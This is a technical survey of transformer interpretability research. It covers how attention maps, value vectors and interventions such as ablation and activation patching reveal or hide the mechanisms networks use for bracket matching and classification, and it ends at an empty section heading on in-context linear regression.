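A string of brackets is balanced if each closing bracket matches the most recent unclosed opening bracket and every opening bracket is eventually closed. The string ( [ ] ) is balanced, but ( [ ) ] is not. The balanced strings with $k$ types of bracket make up the *Dyck language* $\mathrm{Dyck}_k$. In the bounded version, $\mathrm{Dyck}_{k,D}$, at most $D$ brackets may be open at once. Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, argue that the bounded version is closer to human language, where clauses embedded in the middle of other clauses rarely go more than three levels deep.

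An ordinary program parses these strings with a *stack*, a list that it changes only at the end. It adds each opening bracket and, at each closing bracket, removes the last entry, which must be of the same type. The number of entries is the *depth*. For the string ( [ ] [ the stack changes as follows.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ( | [ | ] | [ | ( | ) |
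| Stack afterwards | ( | ( [ | ( | ( [ | ( [ ( | ( [ |
| Depth afterwards | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Position of last unclosed bracket | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Closing bracket allowed next | ) | ] | ) | ] | ) | ] |

A model trained on such strings has to predict the next bracket. Below the maximum depth, any opening bracket may come next, but the only closing bracket allowed is the one that matches the last unclosed bracket. The model therefore needs that bracket's type, even though any number of completed pairs can lie between it and the current position.

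### Attention that follows the stack

Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020), in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, trained two-layer transformers with four heads per layer on strings of up to 50 brackets. Some of the models received a start symbol before each string. A string counted as right only if the model gave the exact set of allowed next brackets at every position. With two bracket types, the models that received the start symbol got 93% of strings of length 76 to 100 right, and 59% of strings of length 102 to 126. Models without it got 15% of the shorter strings right and almost none of the longer ones.

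In the second-layer maps of the models with a start symbol, nearly all the attention from each position went to the last unclosed bracket, or to the start symbol if the stack was empty. To check this on many strings, Ebrahimi and colleagues defined a string as *compatible* with a stack if, at every closing bracket that leaves another bracket open, at least one head gives its highest weight to the last unclosed bracket. This test is more lenient than the alignment score in the $k$-hop experiments, because it doesn't measure how much attention the bracket gets and any of four heads can qualify. At training lengths, every string tested was compatible. At lengths from 50 to 100, compatibility and accuracy declined together, with a correlation of about 0.9 or more.

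On two-type strings of 40 to 50 brackets, the models without a start symbol had close to perfect accuracy but almost zero compatibility, so they must have found the right bracket type without stack-like attention. They failed on longer strings, but this does not show that a network needs stack-like attention to follow the general rule. Wen and colleagues later proved that a network can follow the rule at any length without it.

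### A construction that reads the top of the stack

Yao and colleagues constructed a two-layer transformer that produces the attention map Ebrahimi and colleagues saw. Its first layer computes the nesting depth at each position, and its second layer uses that depth to find the last unclosed bracket.

To compute the depth, a head attends equally to every position so far. The value is $+1$ for an opening bracket and $-1$ for a closing one, so the average at position $i$ is $\delta_i/i$, where $\delta_i$ is the depth. At position 6 in the example it is $2/6$. The division by $i$ is a nuisance, since the same depth gives a different number at each position. The construction removes it with *layer normalisation*, a standard step that rescales a vector to a fixed length. The pair $(D+2-\delta_i,\ \delta_i)/i$ points in the same direction whatever $i$ is, so after rescaling only an angle remains:

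$$\theta(\delta) = \arctan\frac{\delta}{D+2-\delta}.$$

For $D = 3$, depths 0 to 3 become angles of about 0, 14, 34 and 56 degrees.

In the second layer, position $i$ gives position $j$ the score

$$s_{ij} = 20D^2\cos\big(\theta(\delta_i)-\theta(\delta_j)\big) + 2o_j + \frac{j}{n},$$

where $o_j$ is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for a closing one, and $n$ is the length of the string. The first term is so large that a position at the wrong depth always loses. The second term favours opening brackets, and the third breaks ties in favour of later positions. The winner is therefore the latest opening bracket with the current depth. This must be the last unclosed bracket, because if it had been closed, the depth would have fallen, and only another opening bracket could have brought it back up.

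At position 6 in the example, positions 2 and 4 are both opening brackets with depth 2. They score 182.33 and 182.67, and no other position scores above 181. The construction uses *hard attention*, so the head reads only the highest-scoring position, the square bracket at position 4. A softmax over the same scores would give position 4 only about 52% of the attention. For a softmax to pick it out reliably, the weights would have to grow with the string's length $n$, since the gap between the scores of two such brackets can be as small as $2/n$.

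The proof covers any number of bracket types $k$ and any fixed depth $D$. The vectors need a length of order $\log k$ and a precision of order $\log n$ bits for an input of length $n$. A recurrent network needs memory of order $D\log k$ because it has to store the whole stack, whereas the transformer can look up a single entry in the input when needed.

Yao and colleagues also give a different construction with $D+1$ layers, in which neighbouring brackets that match cancel layer by layer. Yang and colleagues work through a version for one bracket type and depth two. In (())(()()), the first step marks the three innermost pairs, which leaves ()(), and the second step marks those. The heads attend to the nearest unmatched bracket on either side, so their attention maps look nothing like those of the two-layer construction. They also need to attend to later positions, which heads in a next-token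 predictor cannot do.

Two-layer transformers learned all the bounded languages that Yao and colleagues trained them on, with up to 128 bracket types and depths up to 15. They were over 99.9% accurate on closing brackets at the training lengths and over 94% on longer strings. They needed the position code from the construction, a single number that grows steadily with position. Models with the two usual kinds of position code failed on strings with eight bracket types and twice the training length. These experiments measured accuracy. For evidence about the mechanism, Yao and colleagues pointed to the attention maps of Ebrahimi and colleagues. They also used the construction to explain why those maps became less regular at greater depths, arguing that the angle code is hard to extend to unlimited depth.

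### The balance condition

Wen and colleagues asked what all accurate two-layer networks must have in common. They found that once a bracket has been closed, the opening and closing brackets must cancel each other's effect on later predictions.

To state this exactly, suppose that a closing bracket with vector $q$ is reading from earlier positions. Before the softmax divides by the total weight, a position with vector $x$ contributes its exponentiated score times its value vector:

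$$u_q(x) = e^{s(q,x)}\, W_V x .$$

Let $o$ and $c$ be the vectors of an opening and a closing bracket of the same type that match each other. The *balance condition* is

$$u_q(o) + u_q(c) = 0$$

for every bracket type, every depth, and every closing bracket $q$ that leaves something open. (Layer normalisation also subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, so the two contributions need to cancel only in what is left.) The condition applies only when the reading position is a closing bracket. After an opening bracket, the type needed is that of the bracket just read, so the network has nothing to look up.

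The proof resembles the pumping lemma in formal language theory, where repeating part of a string shows what a machine cannot do. The strings ( [ ] and [ [ ] both end in the same square bracket at the same depth, but the next closing bracket must be round in the first and square in the second. Let $A$ and $B$ be the sums of the contributions that the last position receives in the two strings. Inserting $n$ copies of the pair at the start of both strings doesn't change the correct answers, but the sums become $A + nv$ and $B + nv$, where $v$ is the joint contribution of one pair.

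If $v$ is not zero, the two sums point in nearly the same direction once $n$ is large. For example, if $A = (1, 0)$, $B = (0, 1)$ and $v = (0.1, 0.1)$, the two sums are at right angles with no extra pairs, 37 degrees apart with ten, and about half a degree apart with a thousand. Layer normalisation keeps only the direction, so the rest of the network receives almost the same vector in both cases and must give almost the same prediction, which would be wrong in one of them. A network that is right at every length must therefore have $v = 0$. Inserting the pairs inside other brackets proves the same for greater depths.

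The argument depends on three assumptions:

- *A minimal first layer.* The vector that each bracket passes to the second layer depends only on its type and depth, the least that the second layer needs to know. A closing bracket counts as having the depth of the bracket it closes. This is why every inserted pair makes exactly the same contribution $v$.
- *Idealised layer normalisation.* It acts on the output of the attention head and rescales any nonzero vector to the same length, however short the vector is. In practice a small constant stops this from happening to very short vectors.
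- *Squared loss, at its minimum.* The network's outputs then equal the true probabilities of the next bracket. With the usual cross-entropy loss, finite weights could not reach the minimum, because the softmax never gives a forbidden bracket a probability of exactly zero.

Wen and colleagues prove an approximate version for strings of limited length $N$. The pairs can cancel imperfectly, but the largest imbalance compatible with a low loss shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. This makes sense because the imbalances of up to about $N/2$ pairs can add up, and their total must not obscure the effect of the unclosed brackets.

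The assumption of a minimal first layer affects the comparison with Yao and colleagues. In the string ( ) (, both opening brackets are round and have depth 1. If their vectors depend only on type and depth, they are identical, so any head must give them equal attention, although only the first has been closed. These networks therefore can't produce exact stack-like attention on many strings. Yao and colleagues' construction avoids the problem by using position to prefer the later bracket. The theorem shows that networks without positional information can still solve the task, but it doesn't apply directly to networks that have it.

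### Solving the task with uniform attention

The balance condition constrains products of attention weights and value vectors, so many different attention patterns can satisfy it. For example, a head can attend equally to every earlier position, in which case the condition requires only that a closing bracket's value vector be the negative of its partner's.

For the string `( [ ] [ ( )`, suppose the value vector has one entry for each combination of bracket type and depth. An opening bracket adds $+1$ to its entry, and the bracket that closes it adds $-1$ to the same entry. The square brackets at positions 2 and 3 cancel, as do the round brackets at positions 5 and 6. This leaves $+1$ for "round, depth 1" and $+1$ for "square, depth 2", which matches the content of the stack. Uniform attention divides both entries by 6, and layer normalisation scales them back up to about 0.71 each. Since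 the current depth is 2, the feed-forward part uses the depth-2 entries to determine that the next closing bracket must be square.

The first layer can compute depth with uniform attention too, as in the construction of Yao and colleagues. Wen and colleagues thus prove that a two-layer transformer with entirely uniform attention and no position codes can handle bracket strings of any length and bounded depth, using only the causal mask and a start token. *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers* (2024) gives a related constructive proof, in which the network also uses the mask and start token to compute position and depth. The start token's share of uniform attention falls as the string gets longer, so the network can compute the current position from that share.

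The rows of such a network's attention map differ only in length, whatever the input, so the map contains no information about the brackets. All the information about their types and matching is in the value vectors, which the map does not show.

Uniform attention is only the simplest case. Suppose a head gives opening round brackets at depth 1 three times as much attention as the brackets that close them. The closing bracket's value vector can compensate by being three times as long. This ratio must be the same for every reading position, because the value vectors are the same for all of them. Apart from this, and the need to keep unclosed brackets distinguishable, the condition doesn't constrain the attention scores, so many quite arbitrary attention maps are compatible with perfect accuracy.

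### Attention maps from forty seeds

A proof that odd solutions exist doesn't show that training finds them, so Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on strings with two bracket types and a maximum depth of four. Using one head per layer meant that no other head in the second layer could contain a stack-like pattern. The models reached at least 97% accuracy, but their second-layer attention maps typically did not match the stack-like pattern.

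To measure how much the maps differed, Wen and colleagues trained 40 models of each kind from different seeds and ran them all on one string, in which four square brackets open and close and then four round brackets do the same. The *attention variation* between two maps is the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding cells. The table gives the averages.

| Models compared | Average attention variation |
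|---|---|
| Standard training, with position codes | 2.20 |
| Standard training, without position codes | 2.27 |
| First layer fixed to encode type and depth | 0.24 |
| Random attention maps | 2.85 |

Wen and colleagues conclude that different seeds lead to very different maps, since the standard models differ almost as much as random maps do. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because random maps are far from the largest possible distance apart. They spread their attention widely, so two random rows over 16 positions differ by only about 0.11 on average. If two heads instead put all their attention on different positions in a row, that row alone adds 2 to the distance. A value of 2.20 could therefore come from widely spread maps that have little in common, or from sharp maps that agree in every row except one. By comparison, a perfectly stack-like map and a uniform one would be about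 12.6 apart. The examples that Wen and colleagues print are more convincing than the averages, because they show accurate models whose maps visibly differ from each other and from the stack.

In further experiments on prefixes, which may leave brackets unclosed, attention maps differed by averages of 14.51 and 11.92 for the standard models and 0.34 with the fixed first layer. Random maps would need around 1,000 positions to differ by 11, so the high values suggest that the heads focus sharply on different positions.

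When the first layer is fixed, the second layer always receives the same encoding of type and depth, and training from different seeds leads to nearly the same map. Much of the variation across seeds therefore comes from the first layer learning its own encoding, to which the second layer adapts. But fixing the first layer does not make the map stack-like. Other learning rates, or other fixed encodings of the same information, produced different maps that a comparison across seeds alone would have missed, and most of these did not follow the stack either.

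The balance condition predicted behaviour better than the stack-like pattern did. Wen and colleagues measured how far each model with a fixed first layer departed from balance, and tested it on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, far longer than those in training. Models with a larger imbalance did worse. The pumping argument predicts this, since a small leftover from each pair has little effect in a short string but adds up in a long one.

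They then added a term to the training loss that penalises any difference between the network's outputs on a string and its outputs on the same string preceded by a balanced one. This reduced the imbalance and improved accuracy on the long strings. The theory thus led to a change in training that worked, which is better support than a correlation alone. But it doesn't prove that the cancellation caused the improvement, because the penalty directly trains the network to ignore completed pairs, by whatever mechanism. In the experiments on prefixes, a model's imbalance also no longer predicted how well it did on longer inputs.

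### What a single weight matrix can show

Looking at individual weight matrices instead of the attention does not avoid these problems. Wen and colleagues prove that no single weight matrix is enough to identify what a transformer computes, and their result applies beyond bracket matching.

The proof starts with a large transformer whose weights are random, and *prunes* it by setting some individual weights to zero and leaving the rest unchanged. If the random transformer is large enough, with high probability pruning can turn it into a close approximation of any given smaller transformer. This works because the large transformer has many random weights to replace each weight of the small one, and some subset of them adds up to nearly the right number.

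Suppose two small transformers compute different functions, such as bracket matching and an unrelated task. Pruning can turn the random network into an approximation of either one, and the two pruned networks can be identical in any one weight matrix we choose. Someone who examines only that matrix therefore cannot tell which function the network computes.

The theorem rules out any method that looks at one matrix and is guaranteed to be right about every transformer. But the pruned networks were built for the proof and are much larger than the functions they compute require. In ordinary training, an optimiser adjusts all of a network's matrices together, so one matrix may reveal a lot about the others. The theorem gives no estimate of how often two trained networks would share a matrix and still behave differently. The bracket experiments are more relevant to ordinary trained networks, because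 training did produce different attention maps for the same behaviour.

Wen and colleagues also explicitly limit their criticism to "myopic" methods, which look at one part of a network at a time. They do not refute analysis of a whole circuit, meaning a set of components that work together. The balance condition describes how several components combine, and a common pattern was easier to find there than in the attention maps.

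### Later tests on brackets

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) found the stack-like pattern again in two-layer networks with one head per layer, trained on strings with 20 to 40 bracket types and depths of up to 18. In the second layer, between 98% and 99.7% of the attention from a closing bracket went to the last unclosed bracket. The networks depended on this attention. When Sharma and colleagues masked this one link, so that the head could not read that position, accuracy on pairs at least ten positions apart fell by 0.967 on average, compared with 0.014 when they masked a random link.

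The number of bracket types is one plausible reason these models followed the stack when those of Wen and colleagues mostly did not. A uniform head has to fit the whole stack into one vector. Using one entry for each combination of type and depth takes only eight entries with two types and a depth of four, but 200 with 20 types and a depth of ten. The vectors of Sharma and colleagues had at most 64. A compact binary code would still need about 50, too many for their smaller models, which had 16 or 32. Looking up one bracket avoids storing the whole stack, which is the same saving that Yao and colleagues proved over recurrent networks. But the two experiments also differ in string length, position codes and training time, and nobody has varied the number of types alone to test this explanation.

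Yao and colleagues' construction also predicts that the second layer finds its target by comparing depths. The evidence for this is less direct. Sharma and colleagues identified the directions in the network's vectors from which a simple linear model could read the nesting structure, and removed them from the queries and keys. This lowered the attention to the last unclosed bracket by 0.78 to 0.89, depending on how many directions they removed. The head therefore seems to use information about nesting to find its target, but this does not show that it uses the construction's angle code or scoring rule.

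Even here, one additional training run with a different seed reached similar accuracy but did the lookup in the first layer instead of the second. The construction could not do its lookup there, because it uses depths that are not available until the first layer has computed them.

An attention map can also be informative about a network's behaviour without being part of the mechanism that produces it. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 transformers to classify strings with a single bracket type. In the training data, checking for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets always gave the same answer as checking for proper nesting. Strings such as )( satisfy only the counting rule, so they show which rule a model learned. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training, but they split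 into groups by how they classified the new ones. One-layer models never learned nesting, while deeper models learned either rule, depending on the random seed and other settings.

Li and colleagues looked at the maps on familiar strings only. Some heads distinguished positions where more brackets had closed than opened from all other positions, and models with such heads usually applied the nesting rule to unseen strings. Yet when they disabled the heads, they found that some types worked against the rule. Someone who saw a head of one of those types in a single model and assumed that it carried out the rule would have been wrong about the mechanism, even if right about the model's behaviour. The maps were useful as a statistical sign of the rule because Li and colleagues could check the correlation across many models.

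Wen and colleagues left whole-network analysis open, and it has since had some success on brackets. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrite a trained transformer as a program in a language whose operations correspond to attention and feed-forward steps. They then remove as much of the program as they can without changing the predictions much, and accept the result if it agrees with the original network on at least 90% of inputs. This often produced short, readable programs for models that generalise to longer strings, including programs that count brackets in bounded-depth languages, but it did not succeed for models that do not generalise.

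The translation includes the value vectors as well as the attention, so it avoids the main weakness of reading attention maps. But it assumes that a fixed linear operation can replace each layer normalisation with almost no effect. The two-layer construction of Yao and colleagues and the uniform-attention solution both need normalisation to undo the division by position, which no fixed linear operation can do. So a trained network that relied on either trick would be hard to translate this way, even if its algorithm were simple.

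## What an attention map leaves out and how interventions test a mechanism

Every attention map leaves out the value vectors, so it shows only part of what a head does. A network that matches brackets with uniform attention is an extreme case. To find out whether a network uses the mechanism its map suggests, researchers have to change something inside the network and see how that affects its answer.

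### Large weights on short vectors

Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its attention on a position whose value vector has length 0.1, and the remaining 0.1 on a position whose value vector has length 5. The first position contributes a vector of length 0.09 to the output and the second contributes one of length 0.5, more than five times as long, but someone reading the attention map would conclude that the first contributes more.

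Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured how much vector length matters in BERT, a 2018 language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. They ran BERT on 992 text sequences from Wikipedia and multiplied each attention weight by the length of the vector it applies to. Within a head, these lengths typically varied by about 22% around their average, and in the most variable head they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

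The clearest discrepancy involved the separator, a special token that marks the end of each passage in BERT's input. Earlier studies had found that many heads give it much attention. But its vectors tended to be short where its weights were large (a rank correlation of −0.69), so it contributed little. This supports the view that heads attend to the separator when there is no information to retrieve, much as the induction heads of Elhage and colleagues attended to a start token. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones (rarity and length had a correlation of 0.75), which reduced their contribution. The attention map does not show this effect, because attention weight had almost no relation to rarity (0.06).

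Lengths are only a partial correction because they don't capture direction. Two long contributions can cancel, as those of matching brackets do, and a long contribution can point in a direction that later layers don't use.

### Different weights, same output

Suppose a head reads three positions whose values are 0, 1 and 2. The weights (0, 1, 0) give an output of 1, and so do the weights (0.5, 0, 0.5). The first set of weights looks up the middle value and the second averages the outer two, but the rest of the network receives the same number.

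Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that this is common. Let $T$ be the matrix whose $n$ rows are the value vectors, each with $d_v$ entries, and let $a$ be one row of the attention map. Adding a change $\delta$ to $a$ leaves the output as it was if

$$\delta T = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_j \delta_j = 0,$$

where the second condition keeps the weights summing to one. These are $d_v + 1$ equations in $n$ unknowns, so there are at least $n - d_v - 1$ independent solutions whenever that number is positive. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so a small enough step in any of these directions also keeps them positive. In the example there is one direction, $\delta = (0.5, -1, 0.5)$. In BERT, where $d_v = 64$, an input of 128 tokens leaves at least 63.

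How much the attention weights can change without changing the output depends on how concentrated they are. With the values 0, 1 and 2, only the weights (1, 0, 0) give an output of 0, because mixing in either of the other values raises it. Hand-built lookups similarly put nearly all their attention on one position, and they often use perpendicular codes as values, so no mixture of other tokens can reproduce the code of the right one. The output of such a head is enough to identify which token it read, but not which copy of that token.

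*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) points out that attention weights cannot take arbitrary values, because the network computes them from queries and keys. The dimension of the key vectors therefore also limits which alternative attention weights are possible.

Brunner and colleagues suggest removing the part of the map that cannot affect the output, which leaves the *effective attention*. In the example, both (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) reduce to (0, 0.2, 0.4), which still gives an output of 1 but no longer sums to one. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a version that does sum to one. In BERT, effective attention matched the ordinary map for inputs of fewer than 64 tokens and diverged from it on longer ones. The peak on the separator in the middle layers disappeared, which agrees with the results on vector lengths.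 But effective attention is a poor guide to mechanism. In the example, it gives the most weight to the third position, which a head with weights (0, 1, 0) never reads.

### What the attended position contains

In deeper layers, a position's vector contains information about much more than its own token. Brunner and colleagues estimated each input token's contribution to a vector by measuring how strongly the vector responds to small changes in that token. In BERT, a token's median share of the vector at its own position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth, though a linear map could still recover the identity of 93% of tokens from the last layer. The words along the edges of a deep layer's attention map therefore show which positions a head reads, but not necessarily which words the information there came from. The hand-built constructions also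 depend on this mixing. For example, an induction head finds B because B's position holds a record of the A before it.

*Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers* (Mahajne and Moldwin, 2026) traces a small transformer's full computation from attention to output. The trained network has one layer and one head, and its vectors have only two entries, so every internal state is a point on a plane. After a plus sign, the network must output the most recent even number. On the sequence 4 1 + 4 6 9 5 +, the last plus sign attends to the 6. The value vector of the 6 then moves the plus sign's point into the region where the output layer predicts 6. With different value vectors or differently placed regions, the same attention would give another answer. The paper's account covers a single trained model, and in larger networks nobody can inspect every state by eye.

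### The attention-as-explanation debate

In 2019, three papers examined whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. They mostly studied text classifiers in which a recurrent network processes the whole text and a single attention layer then averages the resulting vectors, using one weight for each word or sentence. People often took these weights to show how much each word or sentence mattered.

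Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this in three ways:

- They compared the attention weights with how strongly the prediction responds to each word. On film reviews the rank correlation was only about 0.37.
- They shuffled each text's weights at random 100 times and kept everything else fixed. In many texts the prediction hardly moved, even if one word had originally received a large share of the attention.
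- They searched for weights as different as possible from the original ones that changed the prediction by at most 0.01. They often found weights that were close to the maximum possible distance away. In one negative review, attention moved from "waste" to "was" and the output stayed at 0.01.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed items by setting their attention weights to zero and rescaling the others to sum to one. Removing the item with the most attention usually affected the output more than removing a random item. Yet in 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the predicted class. They also removed items one after another until the class changed, starting either with those that had the most attention or with those to which the decision was most sensitive. The second order often needed fewer removals. It did so on at least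 1.6 times as many documents as the first in every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer.

The mixing of information between words before attention explains part of the problem. Serrano and Smith found that in models without this mixing, attention ranked items about as well as sensitivity did, or better. The correlation Jain and Wallace measured on film reviews also rose to about 0.65 when the network processed each word separately before attention.

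Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had set the alternative weights by hand, separately for each text, and had not shown that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four experiments. First, they trained networks with attention fixed as uniform. On two news datasets, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell by less than 0.01, so learning the attention weights helped little there. For predicting diabetes from hospital records, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Second, they retrained the ordinary model from eight seeds to see how much attention varies by chance. It varied little on short film-review sentences but a lot on the records of patients without diabetes.

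Third, they trained whole networks to copy the original's predictions while attending differently. This worked, though the differences were less extreme than Jain and Wallace had found. On film reviews, such a network scored 0.906, about the same as the original. Fourth, they took the attention weights from each network and imposed them on a simpler model that sees every word in isolation. On film reviews, this model scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with uniform weights, and only 0.700 with weights from a network trained to attend differently. The original weights therefore contained information about which words matter.

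The two sides disagreed less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that networks with the same predictions can have different attention. They argued that an explanation can be useful without being the only one, and distinguished *plausible* explanations, which make sense to people, from *faithful* ones, which describe how the model reached its answer. Comparing a network with a construction requires a faithful explanation. Setting a network's attention weights by hand tests whether its output depends on its map. A network trained to attend differently shows, like the bracket models with different seeds, that good performance doesn't require one particular map.

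How much the attention map matters also seems to depend on the task. Jain and Wallace found an exception in the diabetes records, where a few words determine a positive diagnosis, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction. A film review usually has many words that indicate the same sentiment. In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022), training networks to attend differently worked for classification but not for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Synthetic lookup tasks have the answer in one place, so attention should matter more there than in the classifiers that started the debate.

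Whether attention explains a model's output is still an open question. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) treats attention to the sentences of a legal case as a partial explanation of the model's prediction, and checks it by removing the sentences with the most attention. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) calls the question contested and notes that most of the evidence comes from classifiers. It shifts 16% to 24% of the attention in language models and checks whether their behaviour changes in the predicted direction.

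### Probing, ablation and patching

One way to find information that an attention map leaves out is to train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts an intermediate quantity from the network's vectors. In *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*, Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022) trained a separate probe for each layer on a task with shuffled clauses such as "b = −a; a = +1", in which the model must work out whether each variable is +1 or −1. In a model that applies the same layer repeatedly, the probes could recover variables further along the chain at later layers, at a fairly steady rate, as one would expect if the model resolves the chain step by step. But a probe shows only that information is present, and the network may not use it.

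An *ablation* tests whether a network uses a part by removing it. The experimenter replaces a head's output with zeros, or with its average over many inputs, and measures how much worse the network does. Sharma and colleagues used a narrower version, masking the link to the last unclosed bracket. If accuracy collapses, the network needed that part. The experiment does not show what information the part supplied, since many different mechanisms fail when they lose a part.

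*Activation patching* replaces an activation with one from another run instead of deleting it. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, used it to separate the effect of attention weights from that of value vectors. They studied Pythia, a family of language models with checkpoints saved throughout training, and found the first checkpoint that could do a given task, such as completing a repeated string of numbers. They then ran the previous checkpoint on the same prompt, but with attention maps from the later one. If $S$ is the older map, $S'$ the newer one and $V$ the older value vectors, a patched head computes $S'V$ instead of $SV$.

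Patching the 16 heads with the largest individual effects recovered most of the improvement. The older copy already had usable value vectors and mainly lacked the right attention, so the maps mattered in this case. However, the researchers chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt, and different prompts for the same task gave different selections. On average, about 23% of the heads in either of two selections were in both, compared with about 5% for random selections.

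### An interchange on an induction head

An *interchange intervention* is a form of patching in which a construction predicts the new answer. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs, the *base* and the *source*. They then run it on the base again, but replace one intermediate quantity with its value from the source. Making the same replacement in the construction gives the predicted answer.

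For the induction head, we use A B C D A as the base input, where the correct answer is B, and C A D B A as the source input, where it is D. After the first layer, each position holds its own token and the token before it. We replace the stored previous token at positions 2 and 3 of the base with the one from the same position in the source, and leave everything else unchanged.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
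|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base token | A | B | C | D | A |
| Previous token, base | – | A | B | C | D |
| Source token | C | A | D | B | A |
| Previous token, source | – | C | A | D | B |
| Previous token, base after the interchange | – | C | A | C | D |

The last position attends to the position whose previous token is A, which used to be position 2 and is now position 3. The token at position 3 of the base is still C, so the predicted answer is C.

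This prediction is specific because C is the right answer to neither input. A network that always reads position 2 would still output B. If we had replaced the entire vectors at positions 2 and 3, the construction would have output D, the source's token at position 3. So would many other mechanisms, because the replacement vectors would contain the source's answer. Replacing only the previous-token record tests whether that record determines where the network attends.

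A trained model has no labelled compartments. If a single first-layer head supplies the record, the experimenter can subtract that head's output in the base run and add its output from the source run:

$$x_j' = x_j - h_j^{\text{base}} + h_j^{\text{source}} \qquad (j = 2, 3).$$

Residual connections make this possible. The experimenter repeats the test on many pairs of inputs and counts how often the model gives the predicted answer. The experimenter should also include tests where the predicted answer stays the same. For example, replacing only the record at position 4 should leave the answer at B. The attention map is also useful, since the second layer's attention should move from position 2 to position 3.

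### How interventions can mislead

A trained network may have *backup heads*, which can do the same job as another head and sometimes take over only when that head stops working. Ablating the main head then does little harm, so the head looks unimportant. Backups can also make the result of an interchange misleading. If a second head also records previous tokens, position 2 may still count as a match for A, and the model may keep answering B even though it uses the mechanism in the construction. Replacing the outputs of both heads fixes this, but the experimenter has to know about both.

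Interventions can create internal states that no real input produces. Copying values from real runs reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. After the interchange above, position 3 records that an A came before it, although position 2 holds a B. This contradiction doesn't disrupt the construction, but it might disrupt a trained network, so a wrong answer from the network would not necessarily mean that it uses a different mechanism. Serrano and Smith rescaled the remaining weights after each removal to avoid a similar problem. Without rescaling, the averaged vector would have shrunk in a way that never occurred in training.

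The most serious problem arises when researchers have to search for where the network stores an intermediate quantity. The search produces an *alignment*, a rule for translating between the network's vectors and the construction's quantities. If the rule can be any reversible function, it can calculate the construction's intermediate quantity itself, even if the network never does. For example, if one vector still contains the whole input, the rule could decode the input, calculate the quantity, and after the interchange choose a vector for which the network gives the predicted answer. Many accurate networks could then pass the test, whatever their mechanism. Restricting the search to the outputs of particular heads, or to linear directions, makes such a rule harder to find. It also helps to test the alignment on new pairs of inputs and to run the same search on an untrained network, where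 it should fail.

### Giving a network the right attention during training

The interventions described so far act on a finished network or a saved copy of one. Researchers can also supply an attention pattern during training, to test whether a task is hard because the network must find that pattern. In the LEGO study, a forerunner of this approach, Zhang and colleagues found that BERT could follow longer chains than those it had trained on if it had first been pretrained on ordinary text, but not if it started from random weights. The successful models had heads that attend to identical tokens and heads that attend to nearby ones. Zhang and colleagues proposed that pretraining helped by supplying these patterns, and they report experiments that support this. They also built the patterns into an attention module that needs less computation, and it matched or outperformed ordinary attention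 in large-scale training.

Baherwani and colleagues ran a more direct test in June 2026, using a method they credit to Gopalani and Hu. In their first task, the input is a row of random bits and the output is a second row of the same length. Each output bit is 1 if an odd number of the input bits at certain fixed positions are 1. A matrix $A$ lists the relevant positions, with a 1 for each input bit that an output bit depends on, so the correct attention pattern is known exactly. During training, the researchers added a bonus $c$ to the corresponding scores in every head:

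$$s_{ij}' = s_{ij} + c\,A_{ij}.$$

Adding a bonus $c$ to the attention scores of the relevant positions multiplies their unnormalized weights by $e^c$. A bonus of 3, for example, makes these weights about 20 times as large.

When each output bit depended on eight of the 16 input bits, a one-layer transformer made almost no progress in 10,000 training steps. With the bonus, it learned the task in under 1,000. In the second task, each cell in a row changes according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. The ordinary model again failed to learn within 10,000 steps when the rows had 512 cells. With the bonus, the initial period without progress lasted only about 100 steps, regardless of row length.

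Once the network attended to the right bits, it could evidently learn quickly how to calculate the answer from them. The main obstacle to learning was therefore finding the attention pattern. Unaided runs on an easier version of the task, with three relevant bits per output, support this. Their error fell in sudden jumps, and at one of these jumps, two heads that had spread their attention widely came to focus on the positions relevant to one output bit.

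The speed-up does not show that a network trained without the bonus would learn the same pattern, because the researchers supplied it. A bonus for the last unclosed bracket might speed up bracket matching, even though many networks learn that task without attending to that bracket. We also learn little from the result about what the value vectors contain, since the bonus leaves that to training. In both tasks, the right positions are the same for every input, and Baherwani and colleagues caution that patterns that depend on the tokens, such as those of induction heads, may behave differently.

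## Linear regression from examples in the prompt: comparing weights and predictions

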